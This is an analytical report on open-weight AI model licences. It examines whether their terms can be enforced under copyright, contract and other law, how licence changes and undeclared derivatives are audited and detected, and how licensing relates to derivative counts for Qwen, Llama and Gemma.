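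Even a valid copyright would not make every clause enforceable under copyright law. US courts distinguish conditions on the permission to copy from covenants, which are ordinary promises. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), an appeals court held that World of Warcraft players who used a bot broke the game's terms but did not infringe copyright, because the ban on bots was a covenant. A ban on sharing modified weights directly concerns copying and adaptation, but a ban on military use looks more like the ban on bots. Meta might therefore have only a contract claim against the makers of ChatBIT, even if it owned a copyright in Llama.

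### Which derivatives count in law

US copyright law defines a derivative work as one that recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier work, and courts require it to include protected expression from the original. If copyright does not protect the base weights, a fine-tune is not a derivative work in this sense, even if the licence calls it one. McCabe uses the term "contractual derivatives" for assets that companies control only through their contracts. His examples are service agreements, but the term also fits Gemma derivatives, which Google defines broadly.

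If a court recognised copyright in weights, a full fine-tune or a merged model would probably count as a derivative, because it keeps so much of the original. An adapter is harder to classify. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a company sold extra levels for the game Duke Nukem 3D in files that contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for arranging it. An appeals court still found that the levels probably infringed, partly because they amounted to sequels to the game's story. Like those files, an adapter does nothing without the original, but the comparison is imperfect because weights have no story for an adapter to continue.

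A ban on distillation depends almost entirely on contract, because distillation copies no weights and developers generally claim no ownership of outputs. A contributor to *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, also noted that copyright law does not clearly treat distillation as making a derivative work.

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) takes a much broader view, treating weights as a compressed copy or derivative of the training data, and fine-tuned models and outputs as further derivatives. It leaves open whether a fine-tuned model would itself qualify for protection. If courts adopted this view, it would mainly benefit the people who wrote the training data, and a licensor would gain control only over the parts of that data it had written itself.

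### Getty and GEMA

Courts in London and Munich have considered whether weights can contain copies of other people's works. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the photo agency argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" and that Stability had brought it into Britain. The judge rejected the claim, finding in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the weights did not store Getty's images and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. Tobitt (2025) reported that in December Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

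A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result in a case brought by the music-rights society GEMA against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that their parameters contained reproductions of them. In July 2026 the same court also treated weights as possible infringing copies in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, though that ruling was not yet final. The disagreement is partly factual, because GEMA could show that simple prompts produced recognisable lyrics, whereas the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored no copies.

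Neither the Getty judgment nor the OpenAI judgment decided whether a developer owns copyright in its own weights. If a model contains a song, the songwriter gains a claim against people who copy the model, but this gives the developer no right it could use to enforce a naming rule or a revenue threshold.

The Munich approach creates a risk for anyone building a derivative that no model licence can remove. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a protected work, a company that downloads the weights to its server makes another copy. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) adds that output filters would not help, because the work remains in the file. A fine-tuned model could inherit the same problem, even if the base model was released under Apache 2.0.

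### Contract and the people further down the chain

A contract claim does not depend on authorship. The licensor has to show that the other person had adequate notice of the terms and accepted them. Clicking "I agree" before a download is usually enough, and Henderson and Lemley found that the official sources for Llama and Stable Diffusion required it. This gives the licensor a fairly good claim against someone who downloads the model directly from an official page. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have been more sceptical of terms that are only linked from a page and require no action from the visitor.

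Suppose Ana accepts Meta's terms, fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result without a licence file. Ben downloads it and sells access. Meta can sue Ana for breaking the agreement, but not Ben, because he never accepted it. If Meta has copyright in the weights, Ben infringes it by copying them without permission. Otherwise, Meta has little legal basis for suing him. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with terms changed or missing.

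A flow-down clause would require Ana to impose the terms on Ben. If she does, he has notice of them and may accept them, which solves part of the problem. But Ben's agreement might still be with Ana alone, in which case Meta would have to show that the law lets it enforce a contract between two other people. Wording like Black Forest Labs', under which each recipient's rights come directly from the licensor, makes enforcement easier.

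The clause cannot bind Ben if Ana leaves it out. Meta's claim is then against Ana, who may be a student with no money. The terms are more likely to be lost each time a model is republished. If each person who republishes a model had an 80% chance of passing on the terms, only about half of the models would still carry them after three steps (0.8³ = 0.51). The 80% is an assumption, but at any rate below 100%, most models would lose the terms over a long enough chain.

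The licensor also needs a remedy worth suing for, and safety clauses are among the least rewarding to enforce. A reader commenting on SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions"* (2025) argues that Lemley and Henderson make enforcement look easier than it is. The commenter points out that when someone breaks an acceptable use policy, the harm usually falls on a third party, so the developer's own damages may be zero. The developer could still ask for an injunction. A breach of Kimi K3's revenue condition would be easier to value, since Moonshot could point to the fee it would have charged.

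### When copyright law overrides the contract

Preemption is another obstacle for US developers. Contract claims arise under state law, and the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even when the material has no copyright, because Congress left some material unprotected so that people could use it.

Courts disagree about how far this limits contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone database on CD and put it online commercially, although its licence allowed only non-commercial use. The appeals court enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. A court that follows *ProCD* could easily enforce a non-commercial model licence against someone who clicked to accept it.

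Another appeals court took the opposite approach in 2022. The website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions of song lyrics in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim merely tried to control copying. Henderson and Lemley consider Genius's claim very close to one against someone who distils a model from outputs that the developer does not own. In 2024 a federal judge in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. He rejected contract and tort claims over scraped posts because X was trying to create a private copyright system through standard terms that covered hundreds of millions of people.

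Henderson and Lemley consider bans on training competing models the most vulnerable clauses, because antitrust law and the doctrine of copyright misuse also count against them. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred the customer from making a competing product for 99 years. Henderson and Lemley consider non-commercial clauses less vulnerable, since courts usually enforce promises to pay and some may treat these clauses the same way. The same reasoning probably applies to the 2026 revenue thresholds when they require a company to negotiate a fee. Henderson and Lemley see the strongest policy case for use restrictions, especially narrow ones against impersonation or fraud, because these address harm to people and do not simply restrict copying.

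The clauses most likely to survive preemption therefore often yield the smallest damages. Henderson and Lemley also suspect that companies would enforce anticompetitive terms long before they enforced terms on responsible use. Some developers may not want to sue at all. Many trained their models on scraped websites, so a ruling that strengthened website terms could be used against them.

Responses to their paper mostly accept the legal doubts but disagree about what to do next. SpicyIP reports that an Indian court has rejected the copyright misuse doctrine, but argues that Indian contract law might void a clause that takes away fair-dealing rights. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) defends use restrictions as an option for developers, but accepts that restrictive licences could slow research. Chae and colleagues propose licences written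 for open-weight models, with the use policy built in. Such a licence could fix poor notice of the terms and contradictions with Apache 2.0, but it would remain hard to enforce against Ben because it could not create a copyright in the weights.

### Trade secrets, database rights and trademarks

Trade secret law protects information only while it is secret. A developer could use it against an employee who stole unreleased weights, and Meta might have been able to use it against whoever leaked the first LLaMA. Weights are no longer secret once a developer publishes them for anyone to download. US law also permits reverse engineering, so a trade secret claim over distillation would be weak.

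The EU's database right protects substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents, and does not require creativity. It lasts 15 years and can be enforced against people who have no contract with the maker, which makes it attractive to licensors. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* concludes that the weights of both base and fine-tuned models could qualify. The maker of a fine-tuned model might then own a separate right in it while still needing permission from the base model's owner.

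There are good reasons to doubt that the EU database right protects model weights. A database consists of independent items that people can retrieve individually, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others. The right also requires a substantial investment, and the Court of Justice doesn't count money spent on creating data rather than collecting it. Training arguably creates the weights. The right is also limited to makers based in the EU. A German or French developer could try to claim it, but Meta, Moonshot and LG probably could not unless an EU subsidiary had made the investment.

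Trademark law gives a developer a practical claim against someone who sells an unauthorised model as "Llama" and misleads customers about its origin. The remedy concerns the name, so the seller can usually rename the model and keep selling it. Trademark law is also little use for enforcing the naming clauses of Meta, MiniMax or NAVER against someone who leaves the name out, because it does not normally force anyone to display a brand.

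In the Getty case, the judge found limited trademark infringement because some Stable Diffusion images included Getty's watermark. Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI* reports that she held Stability responsible, rather than the person who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data. A fork's publisher controls only the data added later, so it is unclear who would be liable for a watermark the fork inherited.

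A developer might also use hacking or anti-circumvention law against people who remove a model's refusals. Henderson and Lemley think both would fail for open weights, since the developer has already handed over the entire model. In 2024 the Copyright Office said that bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, does not count as circumvention under the main US statute.

### Why a doubtful clause can still deter

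A company may avoid a model even if it doesn't expect to lose in court. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, advises them to check the licence for limits on fine-tuning and redistribution, investigate the licensing history of modified weights, and plan for changes in terms. Each company-specific licence needs its own review.

The decision can be put as a simple comparison. A company will avoid the restricted model if

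r + pL > v

where r is the cost of legal review, p the chance of a serious dispute, L the loss if one occurs, and v the model's extra value over the best permissively licensed alternative. Suppose that review costs $15,000 and there is a 2% chance of losing $2 million. The expected cost is $55,000. If a similar Apache model would be worth only $30,000 less to the company, choosing it is rational even though the dispute will probably never happen. These figures are invented, but they explain why a weak clause can matter a great deal when good alternatives exist.

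Losing the licence can account for most of a company's potential loss. If a company has built a product on Gemma 3, Google might allege a breach and end its licence. Google might lose a lawsuit over the termination, but the company's customers may not want to wait for the judgment. A hosting platform could also remove the model after a complaint, without a court ruling.

Investors and buyers can make this legal uncertainty worse for a start-up, because they usually ask it to promise that it has the rights it needs to its technology. If the main product is a fine-tune under a disputed licence, the founders may have to disclose the problem, accept a lower price or rebuild on another base model. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models* reports that many organisations assume that weights are copyrightable, although the law is unsettled. A start-up that assumes they are not may have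 to convince its investors' lawyers as well as its own.

An anonymous hobbyist probably does no legal review, and the worst likely outcome for her is losing an upload. Someone making a model for fraud has even less reason to care about its licence. Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictive terms may discourage good-faith researchers without stopping bad actors. They cite Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures, which has no exception for safety research. They also point to evidence that people feel obliged to follow contracts even when a court would not enforce them.

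*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that would void problematic AI terms and penalise companies for accumulating unenforceable ones. At present, a licensor risks little by including a clause that would probably fail in court, while the company deciding whether to build on the model bears the legal uncertainty.

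## How breaches are detected and how often terms are followed

A licence that courts would not enforce could still shape what people build if most people followed it. The large audits compare the licences that people declare for related models and software, or check whether files contain the required notices. Their results suggest that people often ignore licence terms, but the percentages below are not breach rates, because the audits do not measure breaches directly.

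### Licence changes within model families

Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can name its base model and pick a licence from a list. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers these declarations for 1.86 million models. The declared licence changed in about 48,000 (14.98%) of 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative.

Most licence changes ran in a consistent direction. For each pair of common licences, Laufer and colleagues noted which one more often replaced the other, then looked for the ordering of 20 licences that best fitted the data. The Gemma licence and two Llama licences came first, while Apache 2.0 and several Creative Commons and copyleft licences came later. About 84% of the changes went from a licence earlier in this order to a later one. Derivatives of Gemma models that changed licence most often moved to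 Apache or MIT.

The 84% includes some changes that were not from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. MIT comes before Apache in the ordering, so a move from MIT to Apache counts, although both are permissive. A move from Apache to the GPL also counts, although it adds conditions. The ordering was also the best fit to the same data, so the agreement looks somewhat stronger than it would on new data. Still, the drift away from the Gemma and Llama licences is hard to explain as an artefact of the method.

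A derivative can legally carry a different licence tag from its parent. A company can release a fine-tune of its own model under any licence. The Apache licence lets people put their modified versions under different terms if they keep the notices, so a non-commercial derivative of an Apache model may be allowed. The author of an adapter may intend the tag to cover only the small file they trained, while the base model stays under its original licence, but a single tag can't show both licences. The parent's developer may also have changed its own licence after the derivative appeared.

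A model can also breach its licence while keeping the original licence tag. A correctly tagged Llama 3.2 fine-tune still breaks the licence if its public name doesn't start with "Llama", which anyone can see from the name. It also breaks the licence if its maker sells it to a military contractor, but the sale wouldn't show on the model's page.

Many of the people who made these changes were apparently not hiding anything. Laufer and colleagues could count a change only if the uploader had named the parent model, and someone trying to conceal a Llama derivative would probably not list Llama as its base. They suggest that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Carelessness could also explain the pattern. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had documentation containing phrases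 such as "automatically generated", so some uploaders may never have read the parent's licence.

Missing licence declarations are a larger problem for this kind of study. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the licence fields were empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from the models' tags and configuration files. Adding the predictions raised the number of licence chains they could trace from 60,965 to 131,356, and the share of incompatible licence patterns from 34.8% to 36.8%. The most common conflict was a move from a non-commercial licence to a commercial one.

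This result can't establish that the unlabelled models behave like the labelled ones, because a classifier trained on labelled models will tend to reproduce their patterns. A predicted licence also doesn't give anyone permission to use a model whose owner never granted a licence.

### Models used in applications

Open-weight models are often used in software outside Hugging Face. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched the code-hosting site GitHub for Python programs that used them. They parsed each program to check that it loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. Then they compared the model's licence with the licences in the program's repository.

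Of 362,424 links, 128,568 (35.5%) were classified as violations. In 85% of these violations, a model with a machine-learning licence, such as Llama's or one of the RAIL family, was in a project with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the links from such models led to a project that also had a machine-learning licence.

These figures probably overstate how often licences are breached. A typical program of this kind downloads the model from Hugging Face when somebody runs it, so the programmer may have put only her own code under the MIT licence and never distributed the model. Jewitt and colleagues' rule requires the program to include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence. This is a sensible precaution, because users need to know about the restrictions, but whether the model's licence requires it depends on the licence's wording and on what the programmer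 distributes.

The measured violation rate therefore depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Union's compatibility table for software licences to the same stage, the rate was 3.2%, and a table from an earlier study gave 1.1%. Those tables were not built for AI use restrictions, so they are likely to miss real conflicts. The rate under Jewitt and colleagues' own rules falls to 5.3% if conflicts between machine-learning and permissive licences are excluded, so much of the headline figure depends on how one type of clause is read.

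Jewitt and colleagues also built a tool that suggests compatible licences, and it found at least one for 86.4% of these conflicts. Hugging Face could run this check when someone uploads a derivative and warn them before the wrong tag spreads. With a better label, the next developer would know that restrictions exist, although the label would not stop a prohibited use.

### Missing notices under permissive licences

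Permissive licences are a useful comparison because their main duty, keeping the licence text and notices, takes almost no effort. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether models, datasets and applications labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD contained this text and these notices. They downloaded the files likely to hold them and ran a licence scanner, counting a licence text as present if at least 90% of it matched.

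Of 4,077 models, 171 (4.2%) included the full licence text and 197 (4.8%) had a copyright notice. Only 132 (3.2%) had both, compared with 74.2% of the 16,408 applications. Size and legal resources made little difference. Of the 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample, seven (1.5%) had both.

Jewitt and colleagues then examined 2,104 links between applications and the few models that had both items, checking whether each application kept the model's copyright notice. They found the notice in 121 cases, or 5.75%. The rate was higher for datasets, with 16 of 58 linked models (28%) keeping the dataset's notice.

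Missing licence texts seem to result mostly from the design of the platforms, rather than from the deception that the term "permissive-washing" suggests. GitHub users expect a licence file at the top of every project. On Hugging Face, people choose a licence in the model's description, and 97% of the models and datasets with licence information kept it there. A developer that forgets to include the licence text with its own model hasn't breached its own licence, but this creates a problem for anyone who later redistributes the model, because there may be no notice to preserve. One popular text-embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lacks the Apache text and has 907 downstream applications in the audit.

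Jewitt and colleagues argue that such reuse may fall outside the licence and expose users to ordinary copyright claims. This is possible in principle, but a developer that had publicly labelled its model "Apache 2.0" would probably struggle to persuade a court that users had no permission. An application that only loads the model from Hugging Face may not owe a notice, a caveat that also applies to the 2025 audit.

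| Audit | What it examined | Cases | Result | Why a case may not be a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues, 2025 | Licence tags of parent and derivative | 320,065 links | 14.98% changed | The parent's licence may allow the change |
| Ajibode and colleagues, 2026 | Licences along chains of models | 131,356 chains | 36.8% of patterns incompatible | Many of the licences are predictions |
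| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | Licences of models and the applications using them | 362,424 links | 35.5% in conflict | The application may not distribute the model |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | Licence text and copyright notice | 4,077 models | 96.8% lacked at least one | The owner may have omitted its own notice |

Since people routinely omit notices, which take a minute to add and cost nothing, most of them probably don't pass on Google's use restrictions either. This is an inference, because none of the four audits looked at how people used the models or whether they had private agreements with the developers.

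### Tracing an undeclared derivative

To enforce its terms, a licensor first has to know which models derive from its own. The easiest evidence is the base-model tag. In the 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, 29.6% of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face had one. The rest include models trained from scratch and models whose makers left the field blank, and there is no way to tell them apart from the tag alone.

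A model's configuration file lists the settings that software needs to load it, and may also record where the maker got the starting weights. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the configuration file of a chatbot called rockchatbot, and the file still contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. Such a name is a useful clue but not proof, because anyone can edit a text file.

An investigator can compare two models' weights directly if both models are available for download. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this, with the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights.

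The test relies on the internal units of a neural network having no natural order. If someone swapped units 12 and 700 in a layer, along with their connections, the model would behave exactly as before. Similar units in two separately trained models would therefore be in the same positions only by chance. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and changes each unit gradually.

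For two models with the same architecture, the main version of the test works like this:

1. Take the same weight matrix from both models, with one row for each of its h units.
2. Measure the similarity between every row in the first matrix and every row in the second.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Check whether the paired rows have the same positions, using the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between the positions in pair i.
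5. Convert r to a p-value, repeat for every block of the model and combine the results.

With ten units, a perfect match in position gives r = 1. If two neighbouring units swap places, the sum of the squared differences is 2 and r is 0.99. Random pairings give values around zero. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a moderate correlation would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the architecture of the 7-billion-parameter Llama. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values they report for Llama 2 and its fine-tunes were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of these fine-tunes, the mathematics model Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French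 company Mistral, to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The test found no sign of a relationship between two models that Zhu and colleagues trained from different random starting weights, even though the models shared a dataset and an architecture. A second version of the test works across different architectures, but the evidence that its output behaves like a p-value comes only from experiments, not from a mathematical guarantee. This version identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

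A positive result doesn't show which model came first, or whether one derives from the other, since two fine-tunes of Llama 2 are also related. An investigator therefore needs release dates or other records as well. The test also treats a distilled model as independent of its teacher, so it cannot show a breach of EXAONE's ban on training competitors or identify the student models that Google's older terms count as Gemma derivatives.

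**Comparing outputs.** A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights private, so outsiders can only send it prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. The prompts avoid obvious continuations, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" the same way. The tester records how often the possible parent and each control model choose the same next token as the suspect.

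To count as a descendant, the suspect must agree with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent. If the suspect matches the parent on 48% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 40%, the difference is about 3.6 standard errors, which would happen by chance roughly once in 6,000 tries. That passes the strictest threshold the method would apply with ten controls, 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. With only 100 prompts, the same percentages would be 1.1 standard errors apart, which is not significant.

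On two benchmarks totalling over 600 models, Nikolić and colleagues report that 90–95% of their test's flags were correct (precision) and that the test found 80–90% of true derivatives (recall). The models had 30 million to 4 billion parameters, much smaller than those at the centre of the 2026 licence changes.

The test can miss a derivative if heavy fine-tuning has changed its answers enough, and it can wrongly link two unrelated medical models that agree because they learned from similar texts. The choice of controls can also cause errors. If the suspect writes code and all the controls are general chatbots, any other coding model may look like the suspect's parent. If a control itself derives from the parent, it raises the level of similarity the suspect must exceed and can hide a real relationship.

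A distilled model might also resemble its teacher enough to be flagged. Whether that flag is a false alarm depends on how the licence defines a derivative.

Merged models and long chains of fine-tunes have several ancestors, so a test that identifies only the closest one can miss restrictions that come from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a set of models instead. It tests whether the closest candidate is significantly closer to the model being tested than the candidates are on average. If so, it moves that candidate into the set and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate passes.

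Qiu and colleagues ran the method on chains built from 455 Hugging Face models of up to 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, it found both in 96% of cases and returned sets averaging 2.1 models. With enough prompts, the set is mathematically guaranteed to contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. This guarantee mainly protects against missing an ancestor. The underlying test assumes that unrelated models are all equally distant from the suspect, but some will be closer because they share training data. The coverage rate is therefore not enough to show that a particular model in the set is an ancestor.

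A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect service later gives the same answer, it probably runs the model or a derivative. If an unrelated model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each planted answer, the chance of it matching three by luck would be one in a billion.

Such a fingerprint can be strong evidence, but the developer must add it before releasing the weights, and later fine-tuning may weaken it. Every copy carries it, including those used with permission. It also becomes less useful once the developer has to publish the prompt to convince others.

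### Why many flags would be wrong

A test for derivative models may be less reliable on a whole platform than its benchmark accuracy suggests. In the larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two benchmarks, 383 of 531 models were derivatives. Undeclared derivatives are probably much rarer on a platform, so a larger share of the models the test flags there would be false positives.

In a hypothetical example, a platform tests 100,000 uploads, of which 2% are undeclared derivatives. The test catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other uploads.

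| | Uploads | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared derivatives | 2,000 | 1,700 | 300 |
| Other models | 98,000 | 980 | 97,020 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,680 | 97,320 |

Only 63% of the flags (1,700 of 2,680) are correct, even though the test wrongly flags just 1% of models whose makers did nothing wrong. If the platform automatically removed every flagged model, it would wrongly take down 980.

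The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% may be too low for a test based on outputs. If precision in the larger benchmark was 92%, recall was 85%, and all the false flags fell on the 148 models that were not derivatives, the false-alarm rate would be about 19%. At that rate, only about one flag in twelve on the imaginary platform would be right. The real rate is probably lower, because some of the errors may have been derivatives matched to the wrong parent. But a precision of 92% in a sample made up mostly of derivatives is a poor guide to precision on a platform where they are rare.

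Comparing weights would help a great deal. Zhu and colleagues' p-values for true derivatives were so small that a platform could set a threshold far stricter than 1%. It would need a stricter threshold because it would have to compare each upload with many possible parents. Checking 98,000 unrelated uploads against 100 base models takes 9.8 million comparisons. At a 1% threshold, about 98,000 would look significant by chance. At one in a billion, the expected number of false matches is about 0.01, as long as the test's assumptions hold. A sensible procedure would use output tests that take little compute to find candidates, then compare weights wherever they are available.

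A model correctly flagged as an undeclared derivative may still comply fully with its licence. Apache, for example, doesn't require anyone to fill in Hugging Face's base-model field. If a quarter of the 1,700 true derivatives came from models with restrictive licences, the platform would have 425 cases to examine, or 16% of its original flags. For each case, someone would then have to read the licence and find out what the uploader was doing with the model.

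### Who acts on a breach

Platforms are best placed to act quickly, because they can remove a file without going to court. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai. They list licensing and access restrictions, automated checks and openly developed policies among the main tools the industry has developed for moderating models.

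Restricted access, or gating, requires people to accept terms or ask for permission before downloading a model. It gives the developer a record of the first recipients, but not of anyone who gets a copy from them. Gating also keeps out some honest users, such as a student who doesn't want to give a company her name or wait for approval.

The best-documented takedown in Gorwa and Veale's account concerned harmful content rather than a licence. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, used it to publish more than 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the model might stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run it with a click. Hugging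 Face staff eventually blocked all access to the model.

The GPT-4chan case shows that a platform can stop distributing a derivative within days if its staff care enough. It also shows that enforcement depends heavily on attention, because the model was the subject of a popular video and a public argument among researchers. An ordinary fine-tune with the wrong licence tag doesn't get that attention.

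A developer can send a notice to the uploader or the platform, or sue, though the legal grounds are uncertain. Notices are cheap to send, but someone has to look for breaches and decide which to pursue. Developers have more reason to pursue an unpaid fee than a broken use restriction, whether by notice or by lawsuit.

People can publicly expose a suspected breach without the help of a platform or a court. Meta made its statement about ChatBIT after outsiders had drawn attention to the model, and anyone with the weights could repeat the test that linked Miqu to Llama 2. Exposure works best against a company with customers and a reputation to protect. It can also be unfair, because the public may assume wrongdoing once a model is shown to derive from another. Llama 2's licence allows derivatives, so the Miqu result did not in itself show that Mistral had broken it.

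For a company deciding whether to comply, the chance of a dispute is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that somebody acts. If a test would identify 85% of undeclared derivatives but the licensor pursued only one in a hundred of those identified, the risk would be 0.85%. Perfect detection would raise it to only 1%, while pursuing one in ten with the same test would raise it to 8.5%. For most small developers, the shortage of people willing to act is probably a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the accuracy of the tests.

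More enforcement could also make the records worse. Mismatches are easiest to find when an uploader has named the base model but chosen the wrong licence. If Hugging Face began by removing these models, other uploaders would learn to leave the base-model field empty, and derivatives of a flawed model would be harder to find. Warning uploaders and letting them correct the licence tag would avoid most of that damage.

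## Whether restrictions reduce the number of derivatives

Licensors seldom pursue small developers, so a licence reduces the number of derivatives mainly by deterring people from starting. Researchers can't count the derivatives people decide against making, and no published study appears to have isolated the effect of a model's licence on the number of its derivatives. The available evidence consists of counts of published derivatives, a few possible comparisons between models, and research on software and genes.

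### Who gives up

A developer will publish a derivative if

B > T + C + pL

where B is the expected benefit, T the cost of training and testing, C the cost of complying with the licence, and pL the expected loss from a dispute, as before. Under a permissive licence C and pL are close to zero, so the developer publishes whenever B exceeds T. A restrictive licence therefore stops only those people whose net benefit, B − T, is positive but smaller than C + pL.

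The figures below are invented. They compare a company that wants to sell a fine-tune for legal work with a hobbyist who wants to share an adapter for a drawing style. The hobbyist's benefit is the value she places on the fun and the reputation.

| | Company | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit (B) | $90,000 | $400 |
| Training and testing (T) | $40,000 | $60 |
| Compliance (C) | $25,000 | $5 |
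| Legal risk (pL) | 2% of $2 million = $40,000 | 0.1% of $200 = $0.20 |
| Total cost under the restrictive licence | $105,000 | $65.20 |
| Decision under a permissive licence | Publish | Publish |
| Decision under the restrictive licence | Do not publish | Publish |

An anonymous uploader has even less to fear than the hobbyist, because p is close to zero. A company expecting a benefit of $1 million would go ahead under either licence. The licence changes the decision only for developers with moderate profits and something to lose, and nobody knows how many there are.

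Different clauses affect different parts of the calculation. A ban on commercial use removes most of B for the company but none for the hobbyist. A naming rule adds a little to C. LG's right to end the EXAONE licence without cause raises L for anyone planning a long-lived product. A revenue threshold can raise T if the hosts that rent out computing capacity have to pay the licensor.

A company that decides not to publish a derivative of a restricted model can build on another model, fine-tune the restricted model and keep the result private, or drop the idea. If it switches, the restricted model has one fewer derivative but the total number stays the same. If it keeps its work private, the derivative exists but no public count includes it.

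Whatever the licence, public counts miss many commercial derivatives. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives the example of Composer, a coding model that the software company Cursor fine-tuned from a large Chinese model. A company selling access to such a model doesn't need to post the weights on Hugging Face.

Many public derivatives come from people with much less at stake. Hugging Face (2026) found that models from independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Individuals and small groups produced many of these models by quantising, adapting and redistributing other people's. A ban on commercial use could therefore sharply reduce the number of fine-tunes companies sell while barely changing the number of uploads.

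### What the public counts show

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers about 1,500 leading language models, found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Licensing may have contributed to the change, since most Qwen models have an Apache licence and Llama has Meta's custom one, but these figures alone don't show that it did.

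Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by the base-model tag on Hugging Face. They counted only derivatives that had more than five lifetime downloads and whose base model was on their list. They left out files in the GGUF and MLX formats, which mostly repackage a model to run on personal computers. These rules remove many abandoned tests and copies but also exclude derivatives whose makers left the base-model field empty.

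The filter did not remove all the spam. Lambert and Brand say Qwen first became the most common base in June 2024, but also that an unusual jump in that month's data was mostly spam. They describe Meta as leading in the second half of 2024 and date Qwen's rise from the release of Qwen2.5 in September, so Qwen's lasting lead probably began some months after June.

The percentages are shares of each month's new derivatives, so a falling share does not necessarily mean fewer derivatives. Meta's share fell to a quarter of its peak, but if the total number of new derivatives had quadrupled over the same period, people would still have been making as many from Meta's models as they did at the peak.

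Hugging Face published cumulative totals in a second report in August 2026. According to the passage that Constellation Research quotes, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's and 4.7 times Llama's alone, which implies about 58,000 derivatives for Meta, including about 32,000 for Llama. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day from January through July.

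Alibaba claims a much larger number, more than 300,000 derivatives. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported this figure the day after Hugging Face published its own.

| Source of the count | What it covers | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | New derivatives in February 2026, after filtering | 69% of the total |
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | The Qwen family | Over 113,000 |
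| Hugging Face, March 2026 | Every model with a Qwen tag | Over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research | Models based on Qwen | 151,448 |
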